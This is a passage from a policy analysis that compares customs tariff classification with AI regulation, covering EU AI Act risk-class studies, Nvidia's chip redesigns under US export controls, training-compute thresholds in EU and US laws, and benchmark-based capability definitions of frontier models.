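A much larger successor, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), uses the Act as adopted. A language model collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five models then classified each use by majority vote, and two human reviewers checked every result. The institute gave each start-up the class of its riskiest product. It found 142 high-risk start-ups, 147 with transparency duties and 270 with low risk, and could not classify the other 69, or 11 percent. One of the 69 sold software that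 predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave. The software might be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but the public description did not make clear whether it does.

The models' vote matched the final label for 501 of the 559 classified start-ups, or 89.6 percent. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.84, which looks very good. But the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, so the two were not independent. In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the reviewers moved a start-up from high-risk to a lower class, and they moved none up to high-risk. As a result, the high-risk share fell from 35 percent (197 start-ups) under the models' vote to 25 percent under the final labels, despite the high overall agreement.

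Unclear cases fell from 40 to 11 percent, but we can't attribute the fall to the final wording. The samples and methods differed, and the institute again left out the exemption, this time because there was no official guidance on it.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who would have to classify AI systems at work. They built a web tool that turns the final Act into a series of questions, and 78 employees of a very large company used it on their own AI systems. In the main round, 21 of 67 found particular questions difficult. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, which requires knowledge of some 20 laws. In the pilot, several people misread the questions on prohibited practices because they thought of how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. The study gives no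 rate of agreement because each person classified a different system.

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a test for models in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They had a language model write 339 short scenarios, each to illustrate a specified risk class, and treated that class as the correct answer. A system built on language models scored 0.87 out of 1 on prohibited scenarios and 0.85 on high-risk ones, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Unlike the products in customs benchmarks, which aren't chosen to be typical, these scenarios were written to be good examples of their class. High scores therefore show that a model can recognise typical cases, but most disputes are about atypical ones.

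Studies of agreement among human readers of the Act mostly test related questions. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three people with legal training read each excerpt of technical documentation and scored how well it complied with the Act. Their alpha was 0.651, which the paper calls too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, two readers gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the Act's duties for high-risk systems by type. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most on which duties concerned documents and least on which pointed to risks specific to AI. The paper adds that agreement among people with the same professional background shows consistency but doesn't establish that their reading is right. This limitation also applies to the experts who coded the pearls.

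### How far the two fields can be compared

The headline percentages aren't comparable. A classifier choosing among more than 5,000 tariff codes will almost never be right by chance, while one choosing among three or four risk classes often will. The start-up study also measures how often reviewers agreed with a vote they had already seen, while the customs benchmarks measure how often a model matches a code that someone else assigned.

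The two studies are slightly easier to compare on the share of cases that specialists could not settle, which was at least 13 percent of the products in the customs check and 11 percent of the German start-ups. The reasons differ, because classifiers know what the HDMI cable is but disagree about the rule, while the reviewers of the battery software did not know enough about how customers would use it. Asking the start-ups might have settled some of those cases, so 11 percent could overstate how unclear the Act is. It could also be an understatement, because the reviewers settled their differences by discussion and picked the "most reasonable" class.

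The customs benchmarks can also draw on thousands of official rulings. Courts may later overturn some, as Midwest's case shows, but the rulings still come from outside the study. For the AI Act, the researchers mostly had to supply the correct answers themselves. A proper test would give several lawyers the same detailed files on a few hundred systems and have each lawyer assign risk classes independently. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) partly does this by comparing five experts' readings of the risk level with a software tool's, but it covers only two systems.

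### Agreement when money is at stake

The classifiers in these tests worked from fixed product descriptions and gained nothing from choosing one class over another, but an importer decides what to ship and how to describe it. Any two officers would have agreed that Citroen's pearls were loose, yet that clear category was easy to avoid. Two courts disagreed about the heading for Ford's vans, but in the end a cheap seat did not satisfy it.

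High agreement between customs offices can also hide a disagreement that affects much of the trade. If 24 of the 25 countries then in the EU had charged a 14 percent duty on LCD monitors and one had let them in free, two national offices picked at random would have agreed 92 percent of the time. But as Hoekman and Mavroidis point out, traders have a strong incentive to use whichever port charges least, so a large share of the monitors might have entered through the one country that disagreed. The appliedAI Institute expects a similar risk under the AI Act, where national authorities could interpret the risk classes differently.

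Disagreement between experts is more informative when they have nothing to gain from the answer. If such experts choose different classes, a firm can probably find a reputable one to support the class it prefers. Pressure on the AI Act is therefore likely to start with the unclear cases. Which class firms will prefer is less certain. A 2023 appliedAI study assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. But its successor cites an estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into compliance. The median start-up in the sample had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its risk class. Neither study has data on the classes firms actually declare.

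Some employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues found it particularly useful to learn which systems fall outside the Act, because this could influence what they developed next. That influence need not be bad. According to the appliedAI Institute, software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A developer who drops the employee data to get the lower class also removes much of the risk the law was meant to address. Ford's port workers, by contrast, removed the seats that had qualified the vehicles for the lower duty.

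## Numerical limits on chips and on training compute

Reviewers could not settle whether a start-up's battery software performs a safety function, but two engineers with the same data sheet will agree on how many operations a chip performs each second. A numerical limit removes most disagreement of this kind, but producers can still change their products to get under it. Under the sugar tariff, any officer could match a cargo to a bottle, but producers could darken the sugar before it was shipped. American export controls on AI chips are the closest modern parallel. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, redesigned its products for China after each of the first two versions of the limits, so it is fairly easy to see which numbers it could easily change.

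### Nvidia's chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military and surveillance systems. A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

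Nvidia kept the same processor but slowed the links between chips. The A800, which went on sale in China within weeks of the rule, was an A100 whose links carried 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia slowed the links on its newer H100 and sold that version as the H800. Neither chip needed a licence, because the rule applied only to chips that met both the processing and the link-speed conditions.

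Slow links are a handicap, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a skilled buyer could compensate for them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between machines. The link-speed criterion was therefore easy to work around, both for Nvidia, which did not have to change the processor, and for its customers, who recovered much of the lost performance by giving up about 15 percent of their processing units.

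A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on link speed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From then on, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. Once link speed no longer mattered, the old limit of 4,800 was enough to cover both the A800 and the H800, although Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reported that officials expected the density test to cover them.

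The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed the density test at later redesigns. It feared that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of small chips and combine them, and it presented the test as a way to pre-empt such workarounds. To lower a chip's density, a manufacturer has to slow the chip down or use more silicon for the same speed, and both cost money.

Under the 2023 rule, a chip's treatment also depends on whether it is "designed or marketed" for data centres, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Like "principally designed" in the dispute over Ford's vans, this phrase is hard to apply because it depends partly on the manufacturer's plans. Thea Kendler, a BIS official, said that the agency generally expects a manufacturer to know whether its chip meets this criterion, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. Chips for gamers also came under the rule if they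 scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scored about 5,285. For China, Nvidia disabled part of the processor and sold the card as the RTX 4090 D, with a score of about 4,707. This time it had to give up around 11 percent of the performance.

Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping some chips that fell below the main limits. A summary on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, describes this as a "gray zone" for chips that stay within the limits but defeat the rule's purpose. The zone began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips that scored at least 1,600.

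Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | How Nvidia got under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Not redesigned |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Slower links |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Not redesigned |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Slower links |
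| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Much slower processor on a full-size chip |

Nvidia had to give up far more performance to get under the 2023 limits. The H20 is as large as the H100 but has 15 percent of its processing performance. Nvidia restored the full link speed between chips, which BIS had stopped counting, and gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. How quickly a chip can answer users' questions often depends more on how fast it reads memory than on how fast it performs operations. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training large models but good for running them.

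In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. The government relented in the summer, and in January 2026 BIS went further. It began to consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory speed was the feature that had made the H20 attractive. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, with a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit above which a chip needs a licence.

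A customs court would probably have regarded the A800 as legitimate tariff engineering, since Nvidia sold it openly and its links really were slower when it reached China. BIS responded by choosing another criterion, as Congress had done with the dark sugar. This took BIS one year, while Congress had taken two after losing in court. BIS could act quickly because it can put a rule into force before inviting comments. Companies complained that the 2022 rule had caught them unprepared and that only a few experts could understand it. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified the calculation. It refused to delay such rules by six months because Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile.

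### Counting the operations in a training run

The limits on chips apply to speed, in operations per second, while the thresholds in AI laws apply to the total number of operations used in training. Both count floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation.

The total for a language model is easy to estimate if the developer discloses two figures. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six in all:

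training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Meta's report. This is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

An outsider who does not know the number of tokens can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Meta says it used 30.84 million hours of H100 time, and an H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's ran at about 35 percent of full speed. Anyone estimating from chip-hours has to guess that percentage, and in this case the guess determines whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

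Developers and regulators also need to agree on which operations count. After the main run, developers usually train a model further on selected examples or by rewarding good answers, and they may use other models to write some of the training text. California's statute counts later training that a developer applies to its own or an existing model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, and they accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

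### The thresholds in law and in draft

| Law or proposal | Operations | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue, for the strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | 10²⁶ | Revenue test for every "frontier developer" |
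| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research and development |

The EU's default threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, as does an importer who challenges Customs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

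Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a firm could use 10²⁵ operations to retrain that model and stay under the limit for modifiers. However, a developer that used slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to train a new model would have to notify the Commission.

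In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, compares their definitions, all of which use 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only if the computing for a training run cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that a developer made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Removing the cost floor widened the law, and will widen it further as chips get cheaper, but removing the distillation clause narrowed it, because a small model that imitates a frontier model can take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

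The Great American AI Act, which Representative Obernolte published as a discussion draft in June 2026, adopts the states' compute threshold but adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that test, a laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue could train the world's most capable model without owing any duties. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Trahan introduced in July, closes that gap by applying its basic duties as soon as a developer crosses the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. For the heavier duties, the bill also considers spending on AI development, defined strictly enough to rule out creative accounting. Roughly five companies would fall in the top tier. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would instead define frontier models by capability, according to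 the law firm King & Spalding.

### The quarrel over 10²⁵

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed California's bill in 2025, it called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed 10²⁵, together with the money test in the table above. Anthropic had lowered its preferred threshold tenfold while the largest training runs were growing.

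On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive. Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised it because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model.

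David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the opposite objection. In a post the next day, he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would bear costs that well-funded laboratories could easily absorb. The threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

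Sacks is right about the ratio, but the money test probably matters more to start-ups than the compute line does. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints. If the draft keeps the framework's money test, a start-up would owe nothing until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. Few companies do either. (Cimino also discussed "risk thresholds", but he meant the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, which the draft copied from California law.)

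### How a fixed line ages

The Biden administration set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when no model had reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model to reach it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The paper also projects how many models will follow.

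| Notable models above 10²⁶ | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection assumes that past trends continue, with the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. The conservative projection assumes that investment levels off after developers finish the computing clusters already under construction, and that only one or two companies keep spending at the top level. Even under the conservative projection, about 60 models in 2030 would exceed a compute threshold that no model had crossed in 2024.

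These numbers are low for legal purposes because Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set new records. At 10²³ operations, it found at least 324 models but considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts a model and its later versions once, so a law that treated every version as a separate model would cover more. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

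The EU's lower threshold will cover more models sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

These counts make a fixed threshold look too low, but gains in training efficiency make it look too high, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months.

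DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on that rate. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier and was no more capable, are around 2 × 10²⁵, or about six times as many. Halving every eight months would cut the compute by a factor of 6.2 over that period.

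The next table starts with a run of 10²⁶ operations and applies both trends, assuming that they continue.

| Years later | Operations needed to match the original model | Operations in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ |

A developer could match the original model with a tenth of the compute after about 27 months, or between 17 months and almost four years across the range of rates. The central estimate, counted from Grok-3's release, is spring 2027. By then, a model as capable as the first one to cross California's line could be trained with little enough compute to avoid the EU's presumption as well.

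Lawmakers who want to correct a fixed threshold must therefore decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover only the handful of leading developers has to rise with the largest training runs, by a factor of 100 in three years. It has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, because more developers can afford such a model each year. The Center for Data Innovation and Sacks want to keep the category small. Anthropic's move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes sense if the concern is what a model can do, regardless of how many better models exist. Most of the laws are vague about their purpose. They refer to the frontier, which is relative, but justify their duties by absolute harms such as mass casualties.

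One alternative is to regulate models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. The number of regulated models would stay manageable: Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 models released in 2030 would meet that test, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 14 to 16 a year up to 2028. But developers could not be sure before training whether the law would apply to them, since that would depend on what their rivals did. Older models would also drop out of regulation as the largest run grew, although they would be no less dangerous than before. The other option is to revise a fixed threshold periodically, as the Commission has the power to do.

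### Reaching the same capability with less counted compute

Some techniques let a developer build a highly capable model without a large training run of its own. The Center for Data Innovation lists several that start from an existing model. In distillation, a new model learns from the existing model's outputs and gains much of its ability. Developers can also remove some of a model's parameters (pruning) or store them less precisely (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run without much new training. In sparse upcycling, they use a finished model as the starting point for a larger one.

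When a developer modifies an existing model, the count often leaves out the compute used to train the original. Another company may have recorded that compute, or the law may count only what the new developer used. New York's distillation clause would have closed this gap for distillation, and the Commission's one-third rule covers only very heavy modification.

Another technique shifts compute from training to use. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so part of its ability comes from the compute used on each question. None of the thresholds counts this compute. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability if one runs for a minute on a problem and the other runs for a day.

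There seems to be no public case of a firm using any of these techniques to escape a law. The laws are recent, and a firm trying to escape one would have no reason to say so. Developers also have commercial reasons to use less compute. At the efficiency Meta achieved, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $160 million at $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its training. Halving the compute would save $80 million whether or not a law applies. By outside estimates, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, apparently because it was getting better returns from further training than from a bigger initial run.

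In the customs cases, odd extra steps revealed the companies' motives. Ford had no use for the rear seats it fitted, and Heartland had to take its molasses out again. But a developer that distils a model is doing what it would probably have done anyway, so the distillation doesn't reveal its motive. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below a threshold, as Fisman and Wei looked for goods missing from high-duty codes. For now, public estimates of training compute are too rough for that, and few models are near the thresholds.

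Developers have also had little legal incentive to stay below the compute threshold. California's duties mainly concern publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, which cost little compared with a training run, whereas Nvidia would have lost most of its chip sales in China. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, the government could block a model, and repeated violations would bring rising fines tied to worldwide revenue. If Congress enacts something similar, developers will have much more reason to care which side of the threshold they are on.

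### Compute as a proxy: the defence and Hooker's criticism

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Developers already track compute because it determines their budget, and they can estimate it in advance. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs that large. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter to select models that deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about specific safeguards on evaluations of each model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also accepts compute thresholds as a first filter, provided that legislators make them hard to circumvent and keep them up to date.

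The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones because data and training methods have improved. A threshold such as 10²⁶ depends on predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and nobody can do that reliably.

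Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of this. A threshold only has to select a group that includes most of the dangerous models, not predict which abilities each model will have, and among models released at about the same time, those with the most training compute have generally been the most capable. But this reply works only for models of the same age. A single number in a statute has to sort models from both 2023 and 2028, and with compute needs halving every eight months, a 2028 model would need about 1/180 of the training compute of an equally capable 2023 model.

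Hooker also objects that the number of training operations is a poor measure. It leaves out the computation a model uses to answer, and the total over a model's life is hard to track because developers pass models to one another. Lawmakers have partly addressed the second problem by counting later training. They have not addressed the first, which has become more serious since she wrote because reasoning models are now standard. The law firm Cravath warns that efficiency gains may make compute thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

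Hooker still recommends measurement, but with thresholds that move with the distribution of models released each year and an index that combines several measures of risk. Her moving threshold has the same advantages and defects as the relative line described above. An index would be harder to game than a single number, but each added measure needs its own definition and gives lawyers something else to dispute. BIS now assesses chips by speed, density, memory bandwidth and intended market, and companies complained about complexity even when it used fewer criteria.

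Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they appear to. The EU's presumption, which a developer can rebut, is roughly the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. The American state laws are closer to what Hooker criticises, because a model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside them however capable it is.

### The four questions applied to chips and training compute

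Numerical limits make it clearer which chips are regulated than which models are. A chip's score and density can be calculated from its specifications, and only the words "designed or marketed" leave room for argument. Whether a model crosses a training threshold depends on which operations count, and in Europe its classification also depends on whether the developer can show that it is less capable than the best models.

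Outsiders can buy a chip and measure it before or after it crosses a border, but nobody can measure a finished training run. The companies that rent out computing clusters could confirm a developer's figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given these companies duties of their own. The RAISE Act and SB 53 place duties only on model developers. However, a developer knows before training starts whether a run will exceed the compute limit, while an importer often does not know in advance how customs will classify its goods.

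Link speed was like the colour of sugar, because Nvidia could change it and keep what its customers wanted. Processing performance was more like sugar content, because Nvidia could reduce it only by selling a chip that was worse for training. Training compute can be like either. A developer that simply stops training early gets a weaker model, but one that has access to a stronger model to imitate may lose very little. How much a developer loses by staying under a threshold therefore depends on how freely firms can distil or modify other firms' models, which most of the thresholds do not address.

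Numerical limits on chips and on training compute both go out of date quickly. BIS has kept its chip threshold at a score of 4,800 since 2022, but by 2026 it was willing to consider licences for chips with more than four times that score. A limit on training compute becomes too high in some respects and too low in others at the same time, so no single revision can correct it.

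## Capability tests as a legal definition

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a compute threshold measures how much compute was used to train it. Under a capability test, a developer that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the compute should get the same legal result. A law can define the test as a fixed score, a comparison with the best current models, or a list of criteria for a regulator to weigh. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is convenient for trying each approach because several organisations have tested it.

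### A fixed score on a named test

Suppose a legislature had decided in July 2025 to regulate every model that scored at least 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4, its hardest part, had just come out. Most of the people who wrote Tier 4 were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who turned a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer could check. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model then, o4-mini, scored 6.3 percent. That is three of the 48 problems Epoch AI kept private.

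| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

The score for GPT-5.4 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last three scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site 量子位. The article gives the best score at launch as about 5 percent.

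The law would have covered no model at first, and at least three by September 2026. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. At launch, Epoch AI had suggested that some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

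Legislators could respond by naming a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. Astra scored 3 percent and four other AI systems scored zero, so a 50 percent threshold would exclude a model that had solved nearly all of the old test. Whoever picks the test decides how many developers the law covers, and has to guess how fast scores will rise.

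The test can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, removed seven others, and found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath as a whole. Seven months earlier, it had let models process ten times as much text on each problem because they kept hitting the limit. The sugar importers who went to court over the polariscope disputed only how officers should run the test, but an AI developer could also dispute the questions.

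An old pass mark can still be useful. A model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous when fifty other models can do the same, and a law aimed at that danger should cover all of them. An ageing pass mark is a problem for laws meant to cover only frontier models. The EU's limit of 12 copies a minute had the same problem, since it was bound to catch more machines as printers got faster. FrontierMath would suit neither kind of law well, because skill at mathematics is only loosely connected with the harms that concern legislators.

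### A comparison with the best models

The EU AI Act covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, rather than models that reach a fixed score. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but it does not specify a benchmark or how many models count as the most advanced. The presumption at 10²⁵ operations is a shortcut for this comparison.

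Whether GPT-6 Astra matches the best models depends on the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Epoch AI's overall index puts Astra first, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 points on a different index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable 5.1. A sensible regulator would count all of these models but would still have to decide where the leading group ends.

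*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that the regulator run many models on several benchmarks and use a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. The regulator then picks a reference model, whose combined score becomes the threshold. The study applied this method to 33 models and four benchmarks and obtained the weights below, shown with the scores of DeepSeek-V3, one of the 33.

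| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | DeepSeek-V3's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 0.763 | 1.98 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science | 3.27 | 0.551 | 1.80 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 0.662 | 1.52 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 0.884 | 1.75 |

With GPT-4o as the example reference model, the threshold is 0.99. The last column adds up to 7.05 for DeepSeek-V3, and subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives a combined score of about 1.8. Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, so only DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the threshold. The EU's compute presumption gives the opposite result, because only Llama's training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Here the capability score is the better guide, since DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on all four benchmarks.

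The threshold moves quickly, though. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o to represent February 2025, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Nine of their 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but only two reach the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1. They recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Under the Act, the Commission would make these updates through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object to each one, so half of every six-month cycle could pass before the new figures took effect.

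The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so its definition doesn't have to name a reference model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding which developers should undergo independent audits. The rule covers models and systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best.

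Astra easily passed the Forum's test when it came out in September 2026, because it had to beat only models on the market by September 2025. How long it will keep passing depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index it ties with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would stop passing in 2027, once Sol had been widely deployed for a year. On Epoch AI's index it ranks above Sol and would keep passing until a better model had been out for a year. Lawyers could also argue about when Sol's year began, because OpenAI at first limited its release.

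One practical advantage of a twelve-month rule over the EU's wording is that a developer planning to train and release a model within a year already knows which models its own will be compared with. Under the EU's definition, a competitor's release the week before launch could change whether the model is covered.

The lag behind the best models is hard to measure, however. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind on general benchmarks. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, found a much wider gap in October. Its reviewers judged a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 to be generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. A one-year rule would comfortably cover Kimi K3 on the general measure, but the model would be a borderline case on the mathematical one.

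Brundage and colleagues acknowledge several faults in their rule. If progress slowed, very few systems would beat last year's best, so the rule would cover almost nobody. A model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. They suggest adding separate criteria for particular risks, which would cover such models but also give developers and regulators more definitions to dispute.

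### A list for the regulator to weigh

The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, and how many businesses and people use it.

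OpenAI does not usually publish the size or training data of its leading models, so the Commission would have to ask the company for the first few items. Astra's benchmark results are among the highest on record, it can operate a computer by itself, and OpenAI sells it to businesses around the world. The Commission would almost certainly designate it if the compute presumption did not already apply.

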